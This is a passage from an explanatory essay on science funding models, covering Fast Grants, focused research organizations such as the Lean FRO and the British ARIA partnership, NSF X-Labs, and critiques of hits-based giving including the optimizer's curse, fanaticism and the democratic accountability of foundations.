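FAS cites reviews of the research that found that shorter, simpler applications hardly changed which projects won, so the extra time spent on longer ones may not lead to better choices. It also notes that studies have found only a modest link between NIH scores and a project's later impact, and concludes that defenders of the slow process should have to show that it works. The finding about short applications is a good reason to stop wasting applicants' time, but not to expect bolder research, since funders made much the same choices either way.

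The argument is also that researchers choose better problems than committees do. The founders of Fast Grants find it odd that funders judge certain scientists the best people to make discoveries and then don't trust them to decide what to work on. For example, John Bell's laboratory in Ottawa normally engineers viruses to attack cancer, and he could not spend his cancer grants on Covid-19. With a Fast Grant, his team used the same methods to make an experimental vaccine that produced a strong immune response in mice and monkeys. The team also developed a sensor that Bell says laboratories around the world have used to screen drugs.

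Examples like Bell's can't show how often freedom leads to good work. The economist John Cochrane admired the founders' account but warned that it is as easy to subsidize bad ideas as good ones, and easier still to get no new ideas at all (Cochrane 2021). Fast Grants wasn't a full test of trusting researchers either, because it restricted them to one disease and its reviewers rejected about 96% of applications.

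Fast Grants did not set out to find contrarian ideas. The founders say they picked "low-hanging fruit" and the most obvious bets, and that their only unusual achievement was finding a way to pay for them. Their evidence is strongest for sound work that lacked money because institutions moved slowly, and much weaker for ideas that most specialists think are wrong.

### Prestige, connections and thin review

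A reviewer who spends only a few minutes on an application may rely on the applicant's name and university. The founders of Fast Grants expected rich universities to support their own scientists, leaving the program to find good people elsewhere. They did not count reputation in their scoring, yet a large fraction of the grants went to the top twenty institutions, including Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. The founders say many of these recipients had little or no other funding at the time. This suggests the money was useful, but it doesn't show that equally good applicants from less famous places had the same chance. Mills, who admired the program, said it found people with a history of high productivity and invested in them.

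Personal connections are another concern. The program's published list of recipients includes Hsu, one of its founders, for work on Covid-19 biomarkers. His project may have deserved the money, but a public agency would normally keep an official out of decisions about his own laboratory and document how it did so. Karnofsky was willing to accept some conflicts of interest to avoid losing good ideas. Outsiders can judge whether a conflict was worth accepting only if the funder explains how it made the decision.

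In *Not so fast with fast funding*, Holmes and Rubin (2022) accept that fast grants worked as an emergency measure but oppose making them the standard. They argue that doing so would make funding less transparent and less fair, and probably wouldn't bring the promised gains in creativity and efficiency. David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some scientists think the new technology donors see science, like the taxi business, as an industry ripe for disruption. He called massive grants to individuals "deeply problematic". This criticism applies less to Fast Grants, which limited most awards to $500,000, than to the larger programs that came later.

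The founders concede that they put speed ahead of perfection and fairness, and that a 48-hour decision would not suit every program. They doubt that more time would have changed many of their choices, but they did not report testing this, for example by having a second team score a sample of the rejected applications without knowing the first decisions. They want several methods of funding to operate alongside the NIH, not to replace it.

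### Programs that followed

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal agency for research outside medicine, has offered small rapid grants since 1990, before Fast Grants existed. Its RAPID program for urgent research and its EAGER program for untested ideas let staff approve projects without outside review, and usually pay within a month, according to IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH*. The founders of Fast Grants showed that private donors could do the same in biomedicine, and others soon adopted the design.

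Impetus Grants began in September 2021 to support research on aging that was "unlikely to be funded anywhere else". It had a budget of about $25 million, limited applications to two pages and made decisions within about a month. The FAS memo lists several papers that recipients posted less than a year after applying, including an atlas of cells in aging fruit flies and a method for detecting RNA in living cells. These papers show that the scientists worked quickly, but not whether the NIH would have rejected their proposals.

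The Arc Institute, which Collison and Hsu helped launch in December 2021, extends much more trust to scientists. It pays them for renewable eight-year terms and lets them change direction whenever they like. Donors, including Moskovitz and Tuna, pledged more than $650 million. Hsu leads the institute with Silvana Konermann, a Stanford biochemist who worked on Fast Grants and is married to Collison. Arc is a better test than Fast Grants of whether good scientists choose better problems when left alone, though its long terms mean the answer will come slowly. Because Arc selects strong scientists, a fair test would compare them with similar scientists on ordinary grants.

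The label has also spread to AI safety, where the company OpenAI ran a program called Superalignment Fast Grants.

Much smaller grants may work too. David Lang runs the Experiment Foundation, where volunteer scientists choose the projects and most grants are below $10,000. In Good Science Project's *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*, he reports that it made about 250 grants in three years with one half-time employee, himself. He also cites a 2013 study of the NSF program that came before RAPID and EAGER, which rated one in ten of its small grants as having produced transformative results. Lang considers that rate excellent, but gives no comparable figure for the agency's ordinary grants.

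Cowen told Borthwick that governments and foundations were calling him to learn from Fast Grants, though he wasn't sure they could change. Mills doubted that the people who run large agencies would make such a program work. The NSF's experience supports him. In 2009 its director urged staff to spend up to 5% of their budgets on RAPID and EAGER grants, but even in 2020, when the pandemic made speed urgent, less than 3% went to these grants.

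## The case for focused research organizations

Fast Grants paid scientists who already ran laboratories, and the Arc Institute gives its chosen scientists years of freedom. Supporters of focused research organizations (FROs) think some useful work would still not get done, because it needs a team of engineers that a university has little reason to assemble. An FRO hires such a team for a few years to build one tool, dataset or method that everyone can use.

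Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, both former fellows of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed the model in a 2020 policy memo. The next year Marblestone, a biophysicist who had worked at Google DeepMind, founded the nonprofit Convergent Research with Anastasia Gamick to find suitable projects, raise money for them and help run them. According to its *About us* page, Convergent Research has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions and launched almost a dozen FROs. Coefficient Giving is one of the funders.

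In November 2026 Convergent Research announced that Marblestone would step down as chief executive on December 1 and become an adviser. A year earlier, he and Gamick knew of no other organization dedicated to creating FROs, so the model has depended heavily on the two of them.

### Work that earns neither papers nor profit

Suppose biologists everywhere would benefit from an instrument that measured something at a hundredth of today's cost. Building it might take chemists, programmers and hardware engineers five years. University laboratories rely on students and young researchers who need papers under their own names to get their next job, and making a machine reliable produces few papers. A company could hire the engineers, but its investors would expect it to charge for the machine or keep the method secret, so fewer laboratories would use it. So the instrument may never exist, even if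 most experts think someone could build it.

*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025) uses DNA sequencing to show how valuable such a tool can be. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny. Scientists now use sequencing for work its developers never expected, such as identifying species from samples of air or water. Marblestone and Gamick credit this progress to a lucky mixture of government money, academic discovery and industry, and they want to fill smaller gaps of this kind deliberately.

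Sequencing is good evidence for the value of cheap tools but weaker evidence for a new kind of institution, because it became cheap without a FRO and companies did part of the work. The founders make the narrower claim that there are many mid-sized gaps that no university, company or government laboratory is likely to fill. They don't want FROs to replace any of those institutions, and they believe most science doesn't need a FRO.

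### Choosing a problem

Convergent looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. At the top of that range, one FRO costs about as much as Fast Grants gave in total to more than 260 projects. Rodriques treats the figures as guidelines and thinks a team should get the time and structure its mission needs.

In an interview for the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* (2025), Marblestone described how to test whether a problem suits a FRO. The founders should be able to say what they will build, why it would be vastly better than what exists, and how enough people would come to use it. A proposal to investigate a question or form a collaboration doesn't qualify. A project probably isn't suited to a FRO if it is too broad or if an existing institution could do it given more money.

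The biologist who thinks a bacterium causes a common disease would fail this test, because an ordinary laboratory could answer her question. But if the whole field lacked a cheap way to detect such bacteria, and developing one would take twenty people five years, that project might suit a FRO.

Few scientists arrive with such a plan. Drawing one up takes time away from experiments and papers, which makes little sense unless someone is offering to fund the result. So Convergent asks scientists what tool or dataset would unblock their field and holds workshops, while also talking to funders. In April 2025 it published the Gap Map, an online guide to bottlenecks in science and the technologies that might remove them. Marblestone calls its list of opportunities incomplete and preliminary. He and Gamick estimate that perhaps 100 to 200 gaps would suit a FRO. Filling them all at the usual FRO budget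 would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion.

Convergent prefers gaps near what it calls the trunk of the "tech tree", a term from strategy games in which players unlock basic abilities before more advanced ones. A tool near the trunk supports many later inventions. This is Convergent's version of the importance test that Open Philanthropy applied to causes, and it involves about as much guesswork. For example, nobody in the early days of sequencing foresaw most of its uses.

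A FRO also has to plan for the end of its term. It might become a permanent nonprofit, pass its work to a state-supported body, turn into a company, or combine these, depending on what would spread the technology furthest. By December 2025 a few had become nonprofits, and Marblestone expected the first major commercial spinouts soon. The time limit keeps a FRO from becoming another permanent institute that needs money every year. But software and datasets need upkeep for as long as people rely on them, so someone else has to pay for it once the FRO is gone.

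### Measuring proteins and mapping brains

The Parallel Squared Technology Institute, one of Convergent's FROs, works on proteomics, which measures which proteins are in a sample and in what amounts. Genes show only which proteins a cell could make. Laboratories usually break the proteins into fragments and identify these by weight with a mass spectrometer. These machines are expensive, and one machine would take a long time to process samples from thousands of patients one at a time.

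Laboratories can save time by mixing samples and analyzing them in one run. They first tag the fragments from each sample with a chemical whose weight differs slightly between samples, so that the machine can tell the samples apart. The more samples fit into one run, the less each costs. Marblestone and Gamick report that Parallel Squared has described methods that raise the number of samples per run nearly 30-fold.

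In the interview, Marblestone put the gain in "cost-performance" at 27 times. That may be the same achievement, but more samples per run and lower cost per sample aren't quite the same. Each sample still has to be collected, prepared and tagged, so a laboratory's total bill would fall by less than its machine time. A 27-fold gain is also well short of proteomics at a hundredth of the cost, which Rodriques gives as an example of what a FRO might aim for. It would still be a large improvement if other laboratories could reproduce it with their own samples.

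E11 Bio is building an imaging system that aims to cut the cost of mapping the brain's wiring a hundredfold. This mapping involves tracing nerve cells and finding the points where they connect. Marblestone says that FROs have introduced mapping methods that could help make it affordable to map the whole brain of a mammal. E11 can't fully prove this alone. Marblestone and Gamick suggest that a technology like E11's could spread by becoming part of a much larger brain-mapping project. Its value would then depend partly on whether someone funded that project.

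### Proofs that a computer can check

The Lean FRO supports Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Human readers miss errors, especially in proofs hundreds of pages long. If Lean accepts a proof, readers need only trust Lean's checking program and make sure the theorem means what its author intended.

Writing proofs this way is slow, and practical only with good software and a large library of already checked results. Someone has to fix the software's bugs, make it faster and write instructions. Neither a university nor a company has much to gain from doing this for mathematicians.

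Convergent's founders had a hunch that better infrastructure would matter a great deal in mathematics, although much of the subject needs only pen and paper. AI systems then began to write proofs. They make mistakes, but Lean can reject a faulty proof without a human reading it, so researchers can generate and test huge numbers of attempts. Marblestone says that software from FROs has underpinned a new industry of AI for mathematics, some of whose companies are now worth more than $1 billion. Harmonic, a start-up in that industry, is one of Convergent's funders.

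This is the founders' best evidence that they can spot a need early, but the FRO didn't create Lean, which began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Convergent chose it because it already looked useful. The FRO's contribution is whatever improved because a full-time team was looking after the language. AI companies might have paid for some of that work once they needed it, though perhaps later and with less interest in what mathematicians wanted.

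Marblestone lists other results from Convergent's FROs, including the largest map of which drugs act on which proteins and a worldwide atlas of how well the ocean would absorb carbon if people made seawater more alkaline. Datasets like these are easier to check than promises of cheaper technology, because anyone can inspect them and see who uses them.

### What went wrong

Many of Convergent's early proposals copied their milestones from DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, which writes specific numerical goals into its contracts. This didn't work well because even teams with a clear target could rarely say years ahead what they should have achieved by a given date, and they learned most from failed attempts. FROs now keep one fixed long-term aim, set intermediate goals that can change, and revise their near-term plans several times a year. Convergent also advises them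 to set points at which they will decide whether to continue.

The usual measures of a start-up's progress didn't apply to FROs either. New users, higher revenue or further investment show that a young company is doing well, but an FRO may have none of these for years. Its quarterly goals can be as mundane as training a new laboratory manager or rerunning a set of samples.

Flexible goals make a FRO harder to judge from outside. A team that changes its plans several times a year may be learning quickly or may be lost, and a donor who reads its reports will struggle to tell which. Convergent tries to solve this by sitting on each FRO's board and holding the team to its most critical milestones. But Convergent also raises the money, and its reputation depends on its FROs doing well, so it has a reason to play down bad news. Donors are better protected if they and the FRO agree on a point at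 which to abandon the project. Marblestone and Gamick don't say whether any FRO has stopped at such a point.

Money was another difficulty, especially when a FRO needed more of it halfway through. Convergent now tries to raise as much as possible at the start, preferably from several funders, and presses teams to cut their budgets. It would also like to start some projects with just enough money to tackle the first obstacles and find out whether a full-sized FRO is practical. This staged funding would make failures cheaper, but it departs from the original proposal, which recommended five years of money up front. Experienced engineers may also hesitate to leave secure jobs for a project that could close after a year.

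Some founders struggled to make quick decisions, release imperfect work and manage a growing staff, skills that graduate schools rarely teach. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience. Rodriques has seen founders assume that guaranteed money lets them ignore publishing and funders until the work is finished. He thinks they should publish and talk to funders early and often, because that is how they find out whether the work is any good.

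Recruiting for focused research organizations was easier than people had feared. Those who joined included people who had chaired university departments or helped found major corporate laboratories, although large technology companies can still pay more for some specialists.

The founders also learned that a working prototype speeds up research only if people use it, so each FRO now recruits a committee to help it reach users. Partnerships also help. Forest Neurotech, which is developing a device to connect brains to computers, saved months by using an ultrasound chip from the company Butterfly Network.

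### The first British FROs

Convergent's first FROs outside the United States came from a partnership with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency for high-risk research. Nearly 100 teams applied to a joint call, and five won places on a six-month residency to develop their ideas. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) reports that two new FROs launched in April 2026. Meridial received £14 million to build a microscope platform that tracks connections between nerve cells in living animals. Most maps of these connections are made from dead tissue, so they can't show how the connections change as an animal learns or falls ill. Echo Labs received £7 million to measure ecosystems and forecast how they will change.

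The award to Echo Labs is well below the $20 million that Convergent usually sought. Convergent Research calls both awards "initial", so ARIA may be paying for a first stage to see what the teams can do.

Britain has at least one other FRO, Bind Research, which studies proteins that have no fixed shape and are hard to design drugs against. It won initial support from a separate government program through a competition.

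### From Tech Labs to X-Labs

In August 2025 Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress (IFP), proposed that the US government fund 25 independent laboratories called X-Labs. Each would receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years to work on AI for science. IFP's wider X-Labs plan distinguishes three kinds of organization. An X01 is an institute free to explore a broad subject. An X02 builds a defined tool or dataset and closely resembles a FRO. An X03 finds and oversees other projects, as Convergent does.

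In December 2025 the NSF announced a similar program called Tech Labs. *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, describes the plan. The agency would choose about three topics and fund two to four teams on each for a nine-month first phase. One or two teams per topic would then receive $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years. The NSF expected to select teams in the first half of 2026.

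The program ran late. In May 2026 the NSF relaunched it as X-Labs, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years, and asked for proposals on scientific instruments and components for quantum computers. Teams would first receive planning contracts of up to $1.5 million, according to *NSF Unveils $1.5B X-Labs Program to Accelerate Breakthrough Science, Quantum Innovation* (Smith, 2026). In September the NSF opened a third topic, AI for physical systems, and named two more that were not yet open to proposals. No award was publicly known by early December, though the agency may have signed planning contracts without publicizing them. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, has worked at three federal agencies for high-risk research, according to *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026).

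X-Labs differ from Convergent's FROs in size and purpose. A team on the top rate would receive $200 million over four years, at least four times a FRO's usual budget, and the whole $1.5 billion would pay for only seven such teams. In its original announcement, the NSF (2025) said it wanted teams to go beyond papers and datasets and produce technology ready for private investors. The original case for FROs was that they could build tools investors won't pay for because the benefits go to everyone. Rodriques urged federal agencies to support work that is far from any market or given away, because the private sector already does the rest well. A program that judges teams by their appeal to investors could pass over future projects like Lean.

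The money also comes at a bad time for ordinary grants. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough’* (2026) reports that the NSF made about 8,800 new research grants in fiscal 2025, down from 11,000 the year before, and had canceled or suspended roughly 1,400 since early 2025. If spread evenly, the X-Labs funding would come to $150 million a year, under 2% of the agency's $8.75 billion budget. That is small enough for an experiment, though scientists whose grants the agency canceled may disagree.

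Watney sees risks in the design he promoted. Larger awards make choosing the right team more important, and the agency has to oversee that team without getting in its way. He also said the program isn't a true experiment unless it has some way to fail.

### FROs for AI safety

The call Convergent ran with ARIA included mathematics for safe AI. Researchers in this area want computer-checkable guarantees about AI systems or the software they write. Someone states exactly what a program must never do, a person or an AI system writes a proof that the program never does it, and a tool such as Lean checks the proof. Marblestone and Gamick think this could make software more secure. The guarantee is only as good as the original statement. People can write an exact rule for a program that controls access to a bank account, but nobody knows how to write one for "act as people intend".

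One of the five teams in the residency proposed hardware-enabled governance for AI. This means building features into AI chips, or the equipment around them, that let an outside party check where the chips are or what kind of work they are doing. A government could then verify promises made by a company or another country. Neither of the FROs that launched in April 2026 works on this.

The hardware idea suits a FRO in some ways. There is something definite to build, few university groups could build it alone, and chip companies have little reason to develop it and give it away. But it would be useful only if chip companies installed it, and they might not unless governments required them to. A FRO can prepare for that by involving officials and manufacturers early, but it can't ensure adoption.

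Marblestone and Gamick say Convergent is looking into further FROs for controlling AI systems and cybersecurity. Convergent's funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has long supported AI safety, but its public list of funders doesn't show which projects each funded.

### A bet on execution

These examples suggest that a FRO works best when specialists agree that a tool would be useful and doubt only whether a team can build it. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's terms, such a project can be high-risk without being very novel. Barry Marshall's ulcer theory was the reverse, and he could test it without a large engineering team.

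This may explain why Convergent is more favorable to peer review than other critics of ordinary funding are. Marblestone warns against designing a FRO by committee and wants funders to be open to ideas that lack general support. Yet Convergent put all its FROs through extensive peer review and found the comments valuable. Reviewers can point out a flaw in a microscope's design without giving up a belief about how the brain works.

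The founders of focused research organizations (FROs) make a contrarian judgment about which tools matter. In 2020, plenty of mathematicians would have said they could manage without Lean. But a funder that wants to support an unpopular theory will rarely find a FRO useful until the theory's supporters know what they need to build. In AI alignment, a FRO might do more good by building tools that several rival agendas could use.

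FROs also concentrate risk. Convergent counts an FRO as a true success if it changes its field as much as sequencing changed biology. If each FRO has a 10% chance of doing that, a group of twelve has a 28% chance of producing no true successes, though most of them could still leave behind something useful.

So far, the evidence on results comes mainly from people with a stake in the model. Marblestone reported the 27-fold gain and the new brain-mapping methods to the Federation of American Scientists, which helped develop the idea of FROs. The federation's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (July 2026) presented X-Labs as a way to build on what FROs had shown to be possible. Outsiders, including peer reviewers, donors and ARIA, have mostly judged FROs' plans rather than their results. The use of Lean by mathematicians and companies is better evidence, because they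 could have chosen something else. Rodriques himself calls the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

The British program could help show whether FROs are necessary. Five teams completed the same competition, and two had launched by April 2026. If the other three build much of what they planned at a university or a company, FROs are less necessary than their founders believe. If those three projects disappear, the case for FROs becomes stronger, provided that the two that launched deliver what they promised.

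## The case for evidence, expert review and public accountability

Hits-based giving, Fast Grants and FROs all depend on a few people judging work before it has produced results, and much of the evidence for these approaches comes from the same people. Critics doubt that anyone's judgment deserves this much trust. They argue that funders usually overestimate the project they pick as most promising, and that favoring long odds can lead to absurd choices. Some also object to a handful of donors setting a field's direction, however good their judgment.

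### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Suppose a funder estimates the value of many projects, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The project with the highest estimate may be the best, but it may also have come first because the funder overestimated it. On average, then, that project does worse than its estimate. Duke University decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

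In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. The average disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, to 0.54 when they are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart (Smith and Winkler 2007, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*). A simulation error in their original paper had made the disappointment look much smaller.

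Having more options makes the curse worse. Open Philanthropy considered 120 proposals that the NIH had rejected. If all had been equally good, the highest of 120 such estimates would have been more than 2.5 standard deviations too high.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best bet, even though its expected payoff is wrong. This is less reassuring when some estimates are much rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution. Half were "grounded", with small errors in their estimates, and half were "speculative", with errors four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong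 choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives on average as one who chose the highest estimate. The speculative charities were no worse on average, but their estimates were too rough for the donor to tell the good ones from the bad.

A supporter of hits-based giving could reply that the simulation assumes away the reason for funding risky projects. Karnofsky thinks that risky projects vary far more in value than safe ones, and that the best of them are enormously valuable. titotal acknowledges that the right discount depends on how large the errors are relative to the real differences between projects. If speculative charities varied four times as much as grounded ones, their larger errors would call for no extra discount.

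### How far to discount a rough estimate

Karnofsky made a version of the sceptics' argument five years before he wrote *Hits-based giving*. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he attacked donors who multiplied a few guesses together and gave to whatever scored highest. He imagined someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guessed wildly that the same $1,000 could save two lives through medical research. Taken literally, the estimates favor letting the child drown and funding the research.

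He proposed combining each estimate with a prior, meaning what a sensible person would have expected before seeing the estimate. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate did this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three perfect reviews would score about 3.97, well behind one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, which would score about 4.70.

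Charities don't have review counts, so Karnofsky used a more general formula. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior and the errors both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the corrected value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation.

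Suppose a funder's prior for a project's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An analysis estimates the value at 10, with an error whose standard deviation is 3. The estimate gets a weight of 1/(1+9), or one-tenth, so the corrected value is 1. If the error's standard deviation were 1, the corrected value would be 5. If it were 10, the corrected value would be about 0.1, and the estimate would barely change the funder's view. Karnofsky warned that people who cut their estimates to 10% or 20% of their original size to be safe may still be far too optimistic.

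The same formula shows why independent evidence is valuable. If nine analyses with unrelated errors all gave 10, their average would have an error of only 1, and the corrected value would rise from 1 to 5. Nine friends who share the same assumptions would add much less, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. This is a drawback of the exception Karnofsky later made for intellectual bubbles. In his 2011 article, he put the most weight on conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis.

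GiveWell had practical reasons for caution. Its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that staff found serious problems in a leading set of estimates of how much good aid programs do per dollar. GiveWell now multiplies the estimated benefit of treating children for intestinal worms by 0.13, because the evidence that treatment raises their later incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment.

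### When extreme estimates deserve belief

The reply is that a bell curve may be the wrong prior. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a project worth 10 is practically impossible, so an estimate of 10 must be mostly error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a small share of projects accounts for much of the total value, and some projects are that good. Suppose true values follow a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, with half of them between −1 and 1. An estimate of 10, with the same error as before, should then be corrected to about 7, while an estimate of 3 still falls to about 0.8.

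This pattern appears in website tests, in which a company shows a new feature to some users and compares them with the rest. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, a few features accounted for a large share of the gains. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) concludes that in such cases a company should discount middling results heavily and outliers very little.

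In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analyse about 1,500 Bing experiments. They recommend running more and smaller tests when a few successes are much larger than the rest, because even a small test can detect the biggest ones. They also estimate that Bing could test 20% more ideas if it stopped screening them before testing. A philanthropist might take this as a reason to make many small grants with little review, as Fast Grants did.

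But Bing typically tests a feature on about 20 million people and knows how large the random error is. A funder reading a proposal can't measure its error this way, and its errors may be as extreme as the differences between projects. For instance, it may estimate that a drug would save a million lives when the biology behind it is wrong. If enormous mistakes are as common as enormous successes, a very high estimate is suspect again.

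Nobody can calculate the right discount for research grants, because it depends on the spread of true values, and funders rarely learn a project's true value even afterwards. Titotal warns that a clumsy correction can add new errors. Relying on instinct doesn't solve the problem, because a program officer who follows their enthusiasm is still choosing the highest of many uncertain judgments. A cautious funder can at least reduce the error, without having to estimate its size, by paying for a cheap first experiment before making a large grant.

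### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Some critics would object to long shots even if every estimate were correct. A grant with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 trillion lives has an expected value of 10,000 lives, ten times that of a grant certain to save 1,000, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that, for any sure good, some tiny chance of a large enough payoff would be better.

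Most people find this absurd, but the alternatives have problems too. Suppose someone would swap the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a 99.9% chance of saving a million. They would probably also give up a thousandth of that chance for a payoff a thousand times larger. After 20,000 such swaps, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. To avoid ending up there, they have to refuse a swap that looks as good as those before it.

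The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, counts the refusal of such attractive trades as one problem with rejecting fanaticism. Another is that choices can depend on unrelated events. For example, someone might avoid fanaticism by capping total value, so that each extra life counts for less as the total rises. A grant's value then depends on how many good lives there have already been, and a discovery about the population of ancient Egypt could change which grant is best today. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than the consequences of rejecting it.

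Christian Tarsney takes a middle position in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. He argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with very plausible principles, such as the principle that a person's preferences should never be circular. But he finds that the positive case for fanaticism depends on less plausible assumptions. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism could decline to rank some of these gambles against a sure good.

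The optimizer's curse gives a funder another way to resist very large claims. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people unless he gets a few dollars. Karnofsky argued that the error in such a claim is about as large as the claim itself. His formula then adjusts a claimed value of X to X/(X²+1), so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. A larger threat therefore gives less reason to pay. Commenting on Karnofsky's article, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust estimates but denied that a bell-curve prior, or one based on it, was right for this case. With a heavier-tailed prior, the size of the threat might matter after all.

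The case for hits-based giving doesn't depend on fanaticism being right. Karnofsky had in mind odds of around one in ten, and a funder who makes dozens of independent grants at those odds will very probably have at least one success. Even a fairly cautious person could accept that. The charge of fanaticism is stronger against funding justified entirely by a minute reduction in some vast risk, because no realistic number of grants would make success likely.

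### Wanting to be the one who helped

Many donors feel uneasy about long shots for a simpler reason. They want to know they did some good. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this wish can conflict with wanting the world to be better.

Suppose a clinic is waiting for a shipment of medicine that has a 50% chance of arriving. If it arrives, 10 patients will live, and if it doesn't, none will. A donor could fund either equipment that would save 1 more patient in both cases, or a backup supply that would add nothing if the shipment arrived but would save 12 patients if it didn't. The clinic would save either 11 or 1 with the equipment, and either 10 or 12 with the backup. For any number of patients, the backup gives at least as good a chance of saving that many, and for most numbers a better chance, so philosophers say that it stochastically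 dominates the equipment. Yet a donor who insists on being certain to make a difference would choose the equipment.

The damage grows when many donors think this way. Imagine that 1,000 donors can each save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. If they all choose certainty, they save 1,000 people. If they all gamble, they save 2,000 on average and have about a 97% chance of saving at least 1,000. But each gambler has a 99% chance of saving no one, so donors who care about their own record will choose certainty, even though the group would save more people on average by gambling.

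Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, applied this to human extinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She said that someone who wants to be sure of making a difference should avoid the subject, because one person's effort will almost certainly not decide whether humanity dies out early. But someone who is cautious about how the world turns out may have a strong reason to work on it.

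Defenders of the wish to make a difference have tried to repair it. *Better difference-making views* includes the idea of sorting the possible outcomes before comparing them. In the clinic example, the donor would compare the worst cases with and without the backup, then the best cases. The backup adds ten lives to the worst case and two to the best, so the donor buys it.

A sceptic can also accept Greaves's argument and still prefer visible results, because a donor who can see what a grant achieved can learn from it and stop if it isn't working. Philanthropists already lack the feedback that investors get, and a donor who is content never to know whether a grant made a difference gives up the little feedback available. This objection is about learning, though, so a funder could meet it by checking how its failed grants went.

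### Donors nobody elected

A funder could face objections to its power even if all its bets were wise. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large foundations fit awkwardly in a democracy. A company that displeases its customers loses money, and a government that displeases voters can lose office, but a foundation answers mainly to its own trustees and may last forever. In the United States, donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, so other taxpayers help pay for priorities they had no part in choosing.

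Americans once treated the public accountability of foundations as a serious political question. When John D. Rockefeller sought a national charter for his foundation in the early 1910s, his advisers offered to limit its size and to give a group of officials and university presidents a veto over its trustees. Congress never passed the bill, and New York State chartered the foundation in 1913. The foundation's later research on crops is Karnofsky's first example of a philanthropic hit.

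Emma Saunders-Hastings, also a political theorist, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that a gift can be objectionable even when it does good. It may let a donor settle matters that citizens should decide as equals, or put the people it helps under the donor's control. If one foundation pays most of the scientists in a small field, its program officer largely decides which questions they study. Scientists who disagree have a reason to keep quiet, and they can't vote the officer out. This worry is greatest in fields, such as AI safety, that rely on a few funders with similar views.

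Reich still sees a role for foundations because, like Karnofsky, he thinks they can pay for long experiments that companies and elected politicians would avoid. If an experiment succeeds, the public can decide through its government whether to adopt it, and if it fails, taxpayers have lost much less than they would have on a national program. Somewhat similarly, Andrew Carnegie paid for library buildings, but generally only where the town agreed to pay for their upkeep.

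This defense suits hits-based giving well. It justifies a foundation's long shots more easily than its safest grants, since a government could pay for proven programs itself. But it also requires the public to learn the results. Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to publish its reasons and doubts, which was part of how he distinguished boldness from arrogance. The public can't learn from those how a grant turned out, however, and Berger's review of the organization's record didn't name its failed bets.

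FROs have come closer to the pattern Reich describes. Private donors paid for the first ones, and public agencies in Britain and the United States then took up the idea. But the agencies did so before outsiders had judged most of the results, so they were helping to test the idea rather than adopting one already shown to work.

Public funding is also only partly democratic. Voters don't choose NIH grants, and few know who does. They elect the politicians who set the agency's budget and appoint its director, and panels of scientists do most of the judging. A private foundation that disagrees with those panels gives researchers another place to apply. This helps most when several such foundations exist and disagree with each other.

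### What peer review protects

Expert review offers some protection against the abuses that worry Reich and Saunders-Hastings, including favoritism. Any scientist at an eligible institution can apply to the NIH, reviewers use published criteria, and a reviewer with a conflict of interest leaves the room while the panel discusses the application. Unsuccessful applicants receive written critiques. By contrast, Open Philanthropy found Neil King's flu vaccine because two of its program officers heard about it at a small meeting. The grant may have been excellent, but a scientist with an equally good idea who wasn't at the meeting received no critique and may never have known that money was available.

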